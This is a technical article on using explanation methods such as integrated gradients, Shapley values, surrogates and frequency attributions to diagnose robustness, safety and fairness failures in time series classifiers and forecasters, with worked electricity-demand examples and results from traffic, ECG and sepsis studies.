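# Using explanations to find robustness, safety and fairness weaknesses in time series models

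## Time series models, their weaknesses and the main kinds of explanation

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered by time, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the temperature of a machine part or the electricity a city draws each hour. A time series model labels such a sequence or predicts what comes next. Hospitals, factories, grid operators and road authorities use these models where errors matter. The most accurate models tend to be neural networks, and nobody can tell from their weights why they produced a particular output. Explanation methods try to recover some of the reasons by showing which parts of the input drove the output or the error. Engineers can use these methods to search for the conditions under which a model fails and the cause of the failure, provided that a further test confirms what they find.

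### Classification and forecasting

*Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula for both classification and forecasting. The model estimates $P(Y \mid x_0, \dots, x_t)$, the probability of an outcome $Y$ given everything recorded up to time $t$. $Y$ is a label from a fixed list in classification and a sequence of future values in forecasting.

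Checking crimped joints is a good example of classification. In crimping, a press squeezes a metal terminal around the end of a wire to make an electrical joint without solder. Measuring the joint's strength directly destroys it, so factories record the force on the press during each stroke and judge the joint by the curve. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,617 such curves and trained a model to sort them into good joints, joints with missing wire strands and joints in which the terminal had closed on the insulation. The model was 95.9% accurate.

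In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested several forecasting models on LargeST-SD, a dataset of one year of vehicle counts from 716 road sensors. For each sensor, the pretrained models received the last 512 readings, taken every 15 minutes, and forecast the next 12. The 512 readings are the input window, which covers 128 hours, and the 12 future steps are the forecast horizon, which covers three hours.

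A channel is a single series of values, and a recording can contain several side by side. The crimping curve has one channel, a standard hospital heart trace has twelve (called leads), and a widely used electricity dataset has 321. Some channels hold values known in advance, such as the day of the week, and these can improve forecasts a good deal. *$t_0$* (2026) reports that one pretrained forecaster gained 6.3 points of skill on benchmark tasks when it received them.

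*timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) notes that a series of values can also be described as a sum of oscillations at different frequencies, and that the Fourier transform converts between the two descriptions. Hourly electricity demand, for example, contains a daily cycle, a weekly cycle and faster jitter, and its frequency content is the share of the signal that each of these carries. A classifier may depend on a band of frequencies rather than on any particular moment, and an explanation that only highlights moments will then miss what the model uses. A temporal property is a number that summarises a whole series, such as its slope, variability or dominant frequency.

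### Poor robustness, safety weaknesses and unfairness

A model has poor robustness if its accuracy falls when its inputs change. Models that read heart traces (ECGs) lose accuracy when they are used on wearable devices instead of in hospitals, because a wearable may record one lead instead of twelve. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) simulated this change by giving models only the first lead. The existing models lost between 14.5 and 34.9 points of AUROC on average. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 50.

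A weakness concerns safety when the failure can injure people or damage equipment. The size of the error then matters less than what somebody does because of it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives an example for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of these cases than it would have in its training period, and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients. False alarms also do harm, because staff stop trusting a system that raises many of them. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* reports that the widely installed Epic sepsis model, which its developers built on data from 2013 to 2015, raised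 many false alarms at Michigan Medicine on patients from 2018 and 2019.

A model is unfair when it makes errors more often for some groups of people than for others. The difference between two groups' error rates is the error gap. The heart-trace model in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis* (2026) wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of healthy patients aged 10 to 90, but 22% of those under 10 and 15% of those over 90. The error gap between the youngest group and patients aged 10 to 90 was therefore more than 12 percentage points. The gap between men and women was less than 2 points.

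Leaving age or sex out of the inputs does not remove the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry information about group membership. The heart trace is one such proxy. *An ECG foundation model* includes the task of predicting a patient's sex from the trace, and existing models lost 34.8 AUROC points on that task when they had only one random lead instead of all twelve. A drop that large is possible only if the twelve leads carry a good deal of information about sex.

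### How a good average hides a weakness

Developers usually grade a model by its average error on test data not used in training. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) reviews four generations of forecasting benchmarks and finds that all of them centre on this average. If a share $p_g$ of the test cases belongs to condition $g$ and the model's average error there is $e_g$, the overall error is $\sum_g p_g e_g$, so errors in a rare condition barely change it. Suppose children under 10 made up 2% of the healthy patients in a heart-trace test set. Their extra 12 percentage points of false alarms would raise the overall rate by about a quarter of a point, which few people would notice.

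*Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) found that pretrained forecasters had an average error of 5.8 mph on Los Angeles road speeds, compared with 12.9 mph for a lookup of past conditions. But during transitions between free flow and congestion, when a road operator most needs to act, both had errors of about 10 to 11 mph. The average error hid this because most of the sample was free-flowing traffic, which is easy to forecast.

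The model that is more accurate overall can be less accurate on certain days. In tests by Bishi and colleagues, the pretrained forecaster Chronos-2 had an overall mean absolute error of 21.70 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 27.93 for a plain historical average. At weekends, Chronos-2's error rose to 26.14, while the historical average's error fell to 21.57. Nearly all of Chronos-2's weekend increase came on Saturdays, when its error was 67% above its weekday level, compared with 2% above on Sundays.

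Reweighting a test set does not help with conditions that the set does not contain. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 forecasters inputs with simulated sensor and system faults and scored their forecasts against the true future values. TimesFM, another pretrained forecaster, had the second-lowest error on clean inputs, but its error rose 555-fold on average under faults. The LSTM, a much older type of recurrent network, ranked 14th on clean inputs, and its error rose by 7%. Zhao and colleagues placed each fault where it would do most harm, and the very large increases come from two of their four fault types, in which the system itself changes or a fault spreads between channels. The other two types, short local spikes and broken correlations, raised no model's error by more than 18%. N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean inputs, ranked seventh for robustness, so accuracy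 and robustness can coexist to some extent, but the ranking on clean inputs did not predict the ranking for robustness.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in what they mean

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Since $P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, the difference can lie in either factor. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, but a given input still leads to the same outcomes. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, so the same input leads to different outcomes.

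*Going Beyond Static* (Liu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) gives hospital examples of both kinds of change. Before COVID-19, healthy people's blood oxygen was stable. During the pandemic it dropped sharply and kept fluctuating in patients who had recovered, so a mortality model received series of a shape that was rare in its training data. This change in the inputs is in how the measurements vary over time, so counting patients by age or diagnosis would not reveal it. For the second kind, the paper describes two populations with similar health measurements but very different outcomes, perhaps because they differ in living habits that the records omit. Collecting more series without outcomes would not fix the model in this case, because the series look the same as before.

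Neither kind of shift necessarily harms a model's performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) stresses that many shifts have no effect on performance and that some improve it. The traffic tests support this, since the two pretrained forecasters did as well as before or better in seven of the nine shifts that Bishi and colleagues constructed. This is partly because Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of each input window and divides by its standard deviation before forecasting, then reverses both steps. If every past and future reading rises by $b$, the forecast also rises by $b$ and the error doesn't change. But a standard measure of distance between the old and new data grows by $b$, so an alarm that monitors only the data would go off even though the forecasts were no less accurate.

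The Saturday failure may be closer to the second kind. At six on a Saturday morning, a 128-hour window reaches back to Sunday evening, so it holds five working days and no earlier Saturday. It may therefore closely resemble a window that leads into another working day, even though what follows is different. By Sunday the window includes a Saturday, which would fit the much smaller error on Sundays. This explanation is a guess. Bishi and colleagues also tried windows of 48 and 24 hours, but a proper test would need a window longer than a week.

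### What each kind of explanation computes

The model's output is $F(x)$, where $x$ is a series with $T$ time steps and $D$ channels, and $x_{t,d}$ is the value at step $t$ in channel $d$. For a classifier, $F$ is usually the probability of the predicted class, but for studying failures it can equally be the error. An attribution gives each $x_{t,d}$ a score for its contribution to $F$. Some methods give signed scores, which are positive for inputs that raised the output and negative for inputs that lowered it. Others report only the size of the contribution.

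The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial F / \partial x_{t,d}$, which measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in each input value. This is often not what an engineer wants to know. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which a model's output equals its single input up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. A risk model whose output is already at its maximum because of a very high heart rate could behave the same way, and its gradient would then give the heart rate no importance.

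Integrated gradients repair this by asking how the output got from a starting point to its present value. They need a reference input $x'$, the input against which to measure contributions, such as all zeros, an average or a healthy state. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

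In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, for the usual kinds of network, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The computation takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) describes a problem with using this method on time series. The line from an all-zero reference passes through shrunken copies of the series, and the training data may have contained nothing like them, so the model's gradients there may mean little. The choice of reference input is important enough to need separate treatment.

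The Shapley value comes from the theory of sharing costs among several parties. It asks how much an input adds, on average, when the inputs arrive one at a time in every possible order. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs and $v(S)$ the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have reference values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

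The bracket is the effect of adding input $i$ to the group $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly that group comes before $i$. Shapley values also sum to the full change in output, but they can divide it differently. Suppose two sensors read 1 and 3, the reference is 0 for both, and the model returns the lower reading. Whichever sensor is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the first sensor the full 1, because its reading stays the lower one along the straight line from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective, which seems right because both describe the same model correctly. The larger difficulty is the amount of computation. A window of 336 steps and seven channels has 2,352 inputs, far too many to try all orders,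 so in practice people sample the orders or group neighbouring points into segments.

A local surrogate takes another route. A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone trains to imitate another one, so as to explain it in the other's place, and LIME, the best-known local method, does this in the neighbourhood of a single input. Applied to a series, it works as follows. One cuts the series into $m$ pieces, switches off random selections of them by putting in neutral values, and records what the model returns each time. One then fits a linear formula

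$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \phi_k z_k$$

to those outputs, where $z_k$ is 1 if piece $k$ is present and 0 if it is not, giving most weight to versions close to the original. Each $\phi_k$ estimates what its piece contributes. The SHAP software does the same with weights that turn the coefficients into estimates of Shapley values. Mujkanovic and colleagues used it on two classifiers that had to recognise an actor drawing a gun from a record of arm movement. One relied mainly on the draw. The other relied mostly on the absence of a dip at the point where the actor lowers the arm, which raises an obvious worry about actors who lower their arms in some other way.

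A linear formula can be a poor approximation of the original model. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) argues that a surrogate explains nothing unless it reproduces the original model's predictions, which is measurable. *NVExplain* (2026) notes that the match can fail where a forecaster is strongly nonlinear. Even a close match in predictions does not guarantee faithfulness (how well an explanation matches what the model actually uses), because two models can reach the same output from different evidence.

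Counterfactual explanations drop the scores and look for a small change to the input that would change the output. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, give the example of a heart-rate series that a model labels "at risk" and would label normal if one spike were slightly lower. The usual way to find such a change is to search for a series $x^*$ that minimises

$$\ell\bigl(F(x^*), y^*\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x, x^*)$$

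where the first term penalises any output other than the desired label $y^*$, $d$ measures the distance from the original series, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Another method starts from the most similar real series with a different label and copies across the segment that matters most. For someone hunting for weaknesses, a tiny counterfactual is a warning in itself, because sensor noise might produce the same change. The altered series has to be plausible, though. A heart trace with an abrupt jump that no heart could produce says little about how the model will treat patients.

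A prototype is a typical series or segment that represents a class. The explanation consists of the prototypes nearest to the input and shows which known cases the model treats as similar, which may be the first thing a doctor or an engineer wants to know. If a model classifies a joint as good because its force curve resembles those of a batch from one particular machine, an engineer who knows the machines may spot the problem at once.

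### From a suspicion to a tested correction

The work goes in a fixed order. The analyst first locates the failure, ideally as a risk region, which is a set of inputs that has a high error rate and can be described by readable rules, such as "Saturday". The analyst then uses explanations to form a hypothesis about the cause, tests it by intervening on the data or the model, corrects what the test has confirmed, and measures again. Liu and colleagues argue against the common habit of retraining or applying a general robustness method as soon as performance drops, without first diagnosing the cause. A remedy for one cause may not work for another.

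An explanation cannot replace an intervention. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) mentions models that had to predict product quality from sensor data in sheet-metal manufacturing and relied on production speed instead of the forces on the metal. Speed was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. If an engineer sees a high attribution for speed in a similar model, the model may have learned a shortcut, but speed may also affect quality in that plant, or the attribution may be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from the results whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. The engineer can test whether the model uses speed by changing the recorded speed, leaving the forces alone, and checking whether the prediction changes. Finding out whether the model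 should use speed requires trials on the production line at different speeds.

Bishi and colleagues followed most of these steps for the weekend failure, although their hypothesis came from comparing weekdays with weekends and not from an attribution. Models trained only on weekdays could have failed because they had too little data or because the data included no weekends. To test this, they trained the same traffic network, Graph WaveNet, on small datasets of similar size. Its weekend error was 15.35 when the training data included weekends and 29.27 when they covered only weekdays. The missing weekends, not the amount of data, therefore caused the failure, at least for that network. For Chronos-2 the evidence is indirect, since its training data are not public and nobody retrained it.

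The first attempt to correct Chronos-2 shows why the last step matters. An add-on that adjusted the model to each new input window reduced its weekday loss by 13.1%, which would have looked like a success on its own, but raised the weekend error from 26.14 to 27.80. A much simpler rule worked, using the date to choose Chronos-2 for weekday forecasts and the historical average for weekend ones. On test data not used to choose the rule, it lowered the weekend error to 21.57 and the overall error to 20.46. Graph WaveNet, trained in the ordinary way on data that included weekends, still had lower errors, at 16.21 on weekends and 18.50 overall.

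## Choosing what to explain and what to compare it with

Before computing an attribution, an analyst has to make four choices: whether to explain the model's output or its error, which reference input to use, which parts of the series should receive scores, and how to combine the scores from many forecasts. Each choice can change the result, sometimes even its sign. A forecaster small enough to check by hand shows how. It predicts a city's electricity demand in the coming hour as

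$$\hat{y} = 0.7\,a + 0.3\,b$$

where $a$ is the demand in the last hour and $b$ is the demand at the same hour yesterday. If $a$ is 100 megawatts and $b$ is 80, the forecast is 94.

With a reference input of zero for both values, the last hour contributes 70 and yesterday's value contributes 24. With a reference of 90 for both, which might be the usual demand for the season, they contribute 7 and −3, because the last hour was above the usual level and yesterday's value was below it. Both pairs are correct, but the first accounts for the whole forecast of 94 megawatts, while the second accounts for how far it is from the 90 megawatts the model would forecast on a usual day.

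### The forecast or its error

Suppose demand turns out to be 100. The table shows the squared error for each combination of actual values and reference values of 90.

| Last hour | Same hour yesterday | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (reference) | 90 (reference) | 90 | 100 |
| 100 (actual) | 90 (reference) | 97 | 9 |
| 90 (reference) | 80 (actual) | 87 | 169 |
| 100 (actual) | 80 (actual) | 94 | 36 |

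The last hour's value changes the error by 9 − 100 = −91 if it is added first and by 36 − 169 = −133 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −112. Yesterday's value changes the error by +69 if added first and +27 if added second, so its Shapley value is +48, meaning it made the forecast worse. The two Shapley values add up to −64, which is the change in error from 100 to 36.

The output contribution of −3 could not have shown this, because lowering a forecast increases the error only when the true value is high. If demand had been 90, the output contributions would still be 7 and −3, but the error contributions would be +28 and −12, so the last hour would be the harmful input.

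Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, compute Shapley values of the squared error for every single reading in the input window and every step of the forecast. (They explain the negative of the error, so in their results a positive score means that a reading helped.) Their algebra for linear forecasters leads to a short formula. If $q_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the output, $e_0$ is the true value minus the reference forecast, and $e_1$ is the true value minus the actual forecast, then the contribution to the squared error is

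$$\phi_i = -q_i\,(e_0 + e_1)$$

Here $e_0 + e_1 = 10 + 6 = 16$, which gives −112 and +48 again. In a linear model, explaining the error shows whether each input reduced or increased it, but does not change which input matters most in a given forecast. A neural network's inputs interact, so explaining its error can also change the ranking.

Error attributions can also reveal faults that the total error hides. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a test in which the researchers deliberately mislabelled a room for a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. The overall error over time showed only short spikes that were hard to tell from chance, but the error attribution for that room showed clearly when the mistake began. The attribution plots also revealed problems already in the data. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that, with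 a model that predicts deaths, hiding inputs with positive output contributions and hiding those with negative ones both raised the error, so the sign of an output contribution is a poor guide to whether an input is useful.

An analyst can also explain a difference in accuracy between two models. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022) calculated how much correcting a weather model improved its skill on each forecast date, then attributed that gain to the weather conditions when the forecast was issued. This can show when a correction is worth using.

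Error attribution needs the true value, so it works only in hindsight. A single case can also mislead. Yesterday's value increased the error on a day when demand was unusually high, but a weight of 0.3 may still be the best choice over a year. Output attributions are available as soon as the model runs, and they show what the model relies on, whether or not its prediction is right.

### The reference input and the replacement of deleted values

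Shapley values and surrogates both depend on removing parts of the input, but most models accept only complete inputs, so the removed values must be replaced. Replacing one hour of the demand record with zero creates an hour in which the city used no electricity, between two ordinary hours. The linear formula handles this zero like any other number, but a neural network was probably not trained on such a series, so the change in its output may reflect how unusual the input is rather than how important the missing hour is.

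Zero is not neutral for classifiers either. Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP*, trained a fast classifier called ROCKET on 49 two-class datasets and gave it a series made up entirely of zeros. In 42 cases it was more than 95% sure of the class. (If a developer has already subtracted each channel's mean, zero and the mean are the same replacement.)

Replacing values with the mean keeps them in their usual range, which makes it a better default for electricity demand. But replacing a single hour can still leave a jump in the series, and filling a whole window with one mean produces a flat line with no daily cycle. Random noise has a realistic spread, but each value is unrelated to the one before. Meng (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, argues that such replacements produce misleading explanations because they break the dependence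 between neighbouring time steps. Meng proposes training a generative model on the original data and using it to fill each gap with plausible values.

Generated replacements have their own drawback, as the demand example shows. Suppose the two demand values usually match, so the generator fills in a missing value by copying the other and uses 90 when both are missing.

| Replacement | Contributions to the forecast (last hour, yesterday) | Contributions to the squared error (last hour, yesterday) |
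|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70, 24 | −7,420, −2,544 |
| Mean of 90 | 7, −3 | −112, +48 |
| Generated | 12, −8 | −232, +168 |

With zeros, yesterday's value appears to improve the forecast only because any demand is closer to the truth than none. The generated values give yesterday's reading a larger role than the mean does, because a reading of 80 also indicates what the last hour probably was. But they would still give yesterday's value a contribution of −5 if the forecaster copied the last hour and never used yesterday's value. Someone checking whether a model uses a particular input, such as a proxy for sex or age, would then get a false alarm. Fixed values are therefore better for showing which inputs a model uses, although generated values are better for keeping it on familiar inputs.

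The choice of replacement values matters more for some uses of an explanation than for others. Zhao and colleagues compared the mean with values drawn from the training data and with values predicted from the remaining readings. Changing the replacement values moved the average position of the important readings by about one time step or less in most of their nine combinations of dataset and model, and by three steps at most. The ranking of individual readings was much less robust. When they deleted readings in ranked order and filled the gaps with the mean, the Shapley ranking did better than a ranking from deleting one reading at a time in 26 of 27 runs. When they kept the same rankings but filled the gaps with predicted values, it did better in only 11.

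Some recent forecasters can run with missing inputs, so explaining their forecasts doesn't require replacement values. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasts of electricity demand in south-west Germany by shortening the history, marking hours as missing or leaving out whole channels. When no inputs remain, it uses the average demand of roughly the past year as the forecast. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to two more forecasters, partly because sampled replacements can create combinations of inputs that never occur. The scores still depend on how well a model handles gaps, and a missing last day may be rare in its training data.

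Integrated gradients scale the series down instead of deleting parts of it, but the scaled-down versions can be just as unlike the model's training data. Jang and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping random segments of the real series intact while scaling the rest towards zero, and averaging the results.

The reference also has to suit the question. Le Nguyen and Ifrim phrase the question as "Why is o predicted instead of r?", where $o$ is the model's output and $r$ is a value the user picks. They recommend reference series for which the output is close to $r$. For a two-class model, $r$ is 0.5, where the decision flips. They tested this on a hand-written classifier that adds up the frequencies of two waves and checks whether the total exceeds 60. The attributions agreed closely with the known answer when the reference sat near the decision boundary (a similarity of 0.91 out of 1), but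 pointed slightly the wrong way when the reference was all zeros (−0.17). The test somewhat favours their rule, because they also defined the known answer relative to the boundary. For a machine, it may be more useful to compare with its healthy state. A later section covers the references used in studies of wind turbines and road users' paths.

### Points, segments and channels

Scoring each reading separately gives the most detail but takes a lot of computation. A 24-hour window with 14 weather channels has 336 readings and $2^{336}$ possible subsets, so Zhao and colleagues sample random orders of the readings instead of evaluating every subset. To test whether the extra detail is useful, they built data in which the target depended on one channel at three particular time steps and on another channel at three others. Scoring single readings located both periods to within one time step,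 while scoring whole channels identified the channels but not the times.

The choice of unit also affects how much credit an input receives. In another test, two channels carried noisy copies of the same signal. Deleting one reading at a time gave the pair only half of its joint value, because the other copy still carried the signal. Shapley values gave the pair 104% when calculated for single readings and 347% when calculated for whole channels. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the last figure is so high because removing a channel's entire history pushes the input far from any real data. Shapley values always add up to the right total, but a group's share of that total can change when the inputs are divided differently.

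Grouping readings makes exact calculation possible. Hertel and colleagues divide past demand into the last day, the rest of the last week, the rest of the last four weeks and everything older, and add temperature, sunshine and a holiday marker. These seven groups require only $2^7 = 128$ model runs per forecast. However, both inputs in the demand example would fall into the last day, so the group's single contribution of +4 would not show that one raised the forecast and the other lowered it.

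Segments are a compromise for long series, but someone has to choose where to cut. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) adapts the local surrogate method LIME to forecasting and compares several ways of cutting. The simplest uses equal lengths. Another measures how closely each stretch resembles its nearest match elsewhere in the series and cuts where that resemblance changes abruptly. A third divides the range of values into bands and cuts where the series moves between bands. Equal segments worked well on windows of 24 air-quality readings, but cutting at abrupt changes in resemblance did better on windows of 72 traffic readings. In a recurrent network for traffic, altering the parts highlighted using these cuts changed the error 9.3 times as much as altering random parts. In a less accurate network for the same data, almost every way of cutting did worse than chance.

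TSHAP avoids fixed cuts by sliding a window along the series. At each position it treats the window as one input and everything else as a second, so computing the exact Shapley value takes only four model runs, as in the demand example. Each time step then receives the average score of the windows that contain it. This averaging also gives credit to irrelevant neighbouring steps. On the synthetic data, only 49% of the time steps that received a score were relevant. Merging adjacent high-scoring windows and scoring each merged region once raised this to 95%, but reduced the share of relevant steps found from 98% to 78%.

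A surrogate loses whatever its own form cannot express. Written as a linear surrogate for the squared error in the demand example, the Shapley values give

$$g = 100 - 112\,z_a + 48\,z_b$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are 1 if the actual value is present and 0 if the reference has replaced it. The formula is right when both actual values are present or both are absent. With only the last hour present it gives −12, although the real figure is 9 and a squared error can't be negative. What it has lost is the interaction, since the last hour's reading reduces the error by 91 on its own but by 133 once yesterday's reading is in place. Segments hide further detail, because every point in a segment shares one score. Surrogates fitted to random samples can also be unstable. Meng shows two LIME explanations of the same recording of a hand writing the letter E, and they highlight different parts.

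*TsSHAP* (2023) computes Shapley values for a surrogate model that uses readable features, so the scores describe the surrogate rather than the forecaster.

### Frequencies and temporal properties

For a model that relies on frequencies, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, offer an explanation method that needs no retraining. The analyst first converts the series into its frequencies with a Fourier transform, then places the inverse transform in front of the model. The extended model takes frequencies as input, turns them back into exactly the same series and produces the same output, so any attribution method can now score frequencies. If the time scores $R_n$ already exist, there is a shortcut:

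$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{x_n^{(k)}}{x_n}\,R_n$$

Here $x_n^{(k)}$ is the part of the reading $x_n$ that comes from frequency $k$. These parts add up to $x_n$, so the frequency scores have the same total as the time scores.

For two values, the transform amounts to taking their average and half their difference. In the demand example these are 90 and 10, since 100 is 90 + 10 and 80 is 90 − 10. With a reference of zero, the average contributes 90 to the forecast and the half-difference contributes 4, for the same total of 94.

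Frequency scores are most useful when the evidence is spread over the whole recording. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every recording of a spoken "zero" and trained a model to recognise digits. The model learned to rely on the noise and classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the digit. Its time heatmap looked much like a normal model's, apart from some relevance in the silent parts, but its frequency scores were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. Frequency scores can also serve as feedback during training, which a later section describes.

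Vielhaben and colleagues also conclude that a model that sorts heartbeats into five types used a shortcut, but this finding is less certain. The time scores highlighted the sharp main spike of the beat, as a cardiologist would expect. For 44.3% of the test beats, though, the highest frequency score was at frequency zero, which represents the average level of the signal. This may not reveal a shortcut, because an implicit reference of zero favours the average level. In the demand example, the average accounts for 90 of the 94 megawatts with that reference and for nothing with a reference of 90. Shifting the whole trace up or down would directly test whether the predicted type depends on its average level.

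In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) extend integrated gradients to frequencies and other ways of decomposing a signal. They examined a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In a recording where the model's error was less than one beat per minute, the importance scores were concentrated at the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where the error was about 27 beats per minute, they were concentrated at frequencies unrelated to the heart, which probably came from interference such as arm movement. An engineer could respond by filtering out the movement. Kechris and colleagues warn that an unsuitable decomposition can produce a clean but misleading explanation.

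When a rhythm appears only briefly, the analyst can apply the transform to short windows, which gives scores for both time and frequency. *Time is Not Enough* (Chung, Jo and colleagues, 2024) describes two classes that differ in frequency during the same stretch of time, so a time heatmap highlights the same region for both. Its method alters parts of the time-frequency representation and converts it back to a time series before running the model. Across nine datasets, average faithfulness changed little, rising from 0.139 to 0.146 for LIME and falling from 0.131 to 0.128 for SHAP. Short windows also blur neighbouring frequencies. In a synthetic test by Vielhaben and colleagues, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies when the transform covered the whole series, but only 36% did when each window covered a tenth of it.

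Other methods, such as FreqRISE and FLEXtime, learn or sample a mask over the frequencies. According to *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), FreqRISE needs many samples and often gives noisy results, while FLEXtime gives cleaner frequency bands but cannot show when they matter. A developer who is free to choose the model can also build the frequencies into it. *FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a forecaster whose frequency part is a sum of separate contributions. In all five training runs on road traffic data, the forecaster found cycles of about 24 and 12 hours. A separate part of the forecaster handles everything else and has no such breakdown.

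Temporal properties are better suited to finding which series are likely to produce large errors. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) trained a second model to predict, from properties such as linearity and spikiness, whether a forecaster would make a large error. Shapley values for this second model showed that high linearity lowered the predicted risk. The forecaster may therefore struggle with series that do not follow a straight line. However, the Shapley values explain the second model rather than the forecaster, and the less linear series might be harder to forecast only because they are noisier.

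### Combining explanations over a horizon and over many series

A forecast with several steps has a separate set of contributions for each step, so software such as *shapr* (2025) treats a simple forecast of length $h$ as $h$ outputs. Averaging these sets across steps too early loses information. If the demand forecaster predicts a second hour by treating its own forecast of 94 as the last hour's demand, the contribution of the original last hour, measured against 90, falls from 7 to 4.9, then to 3.4 at the third hour. Real models are less regular, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, where the ranking of channels was stable from the first hour for two models of transformer temperature but took 16 or 17 of the 24 hours to settle for two weather models.

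The cause of the error can also change with how far ahead the model forecasts. Kechris and colleagues split a growing, seasonal series into trend and season to explain the forecasts of TimesFM, a pretrained model. One step ahead, both parts were about right. Further ahead, the error rose from 0.2 to 2.14, mostly because the model underestimated the trend by 21%, while the seasonal part was only 5% off. This was a single series, but it suggests checking the trend when a model fails at long range.

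An analyst who averages contributions over many forecasts has to decide whether to keep their signs. If true demand was 100 on one occasion and 90 on another, with the same inputs, yesterday's value contributed +48 and −12 to the squared error. The signed average is +18, so the value increased the error on balance. The average size is 30, which shows how strongly the value affected the error but not in which direction. For errors, the signed average is usually more useful, because the signed averages for all inputs add up to the average change in error. For outputs, it can be useless. In a linear model with the mean as the reference, the contributions of readings above and below the mean cancel, so every input averages zero and average sizes are the better choice.

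Squared-error contributions from series of different scales need adjusting before they are averaged. A city with ten times the demand produces contributions a hundred times as large, which would dominate any average. Dividing each series' contributions by that series' typical squared error prevents this.

Even a fair average can hide the cases that matter. Kreusel and colleagues report accuracy on holidays separately. With the best way of encoding the calendar, the forecasting model Chronos-2 had an error 45% lower on holidays than without calendar information, but only 2% lower on other days. The reduction over all days was 7%, which greatly understates how much the model needs the calendar on holidays, so an analyst should report attributions for holidays separately too.

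## Checking whether an explanation can be believed

An attribution can highlight one part of a series while the model relies on another. Analysts have no correct attribution to compare against for a real model, so they start with artificial data, where they know at least part of the answer.

### Recovering a planted signal

The analyst hides a known pattern in artificial series, trains a model that can tell two classes apart only by that pattern, and checks whether the attributions highlight it. Baer, Grau and colleagues did this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). Each series was 150 time steps of random noise with one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. The two classes differed in either the height or the length of the pattern, which gave eight datasets. For each dataset, they trained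 two kinds of network and computed attributions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which deletes part of the input and records the change in the output.

Their score is $(A - p)/(1 - p)$, where $A$ is the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of how well high attribution scores coincide with the pattern) and $p$ is the share of time steps that the pattern covers. Chance-level attributions score 0 and a perfect map scores 1. On waves of different lengths, integrated gradients scored 0.51 for one class and 0.68 for the other. With the other network, on trends of different lengths, they failed to locate the pattern, scoring −0.02 for both classes, although that network had clearly learned something, since it classified 93% of the test series correctly.

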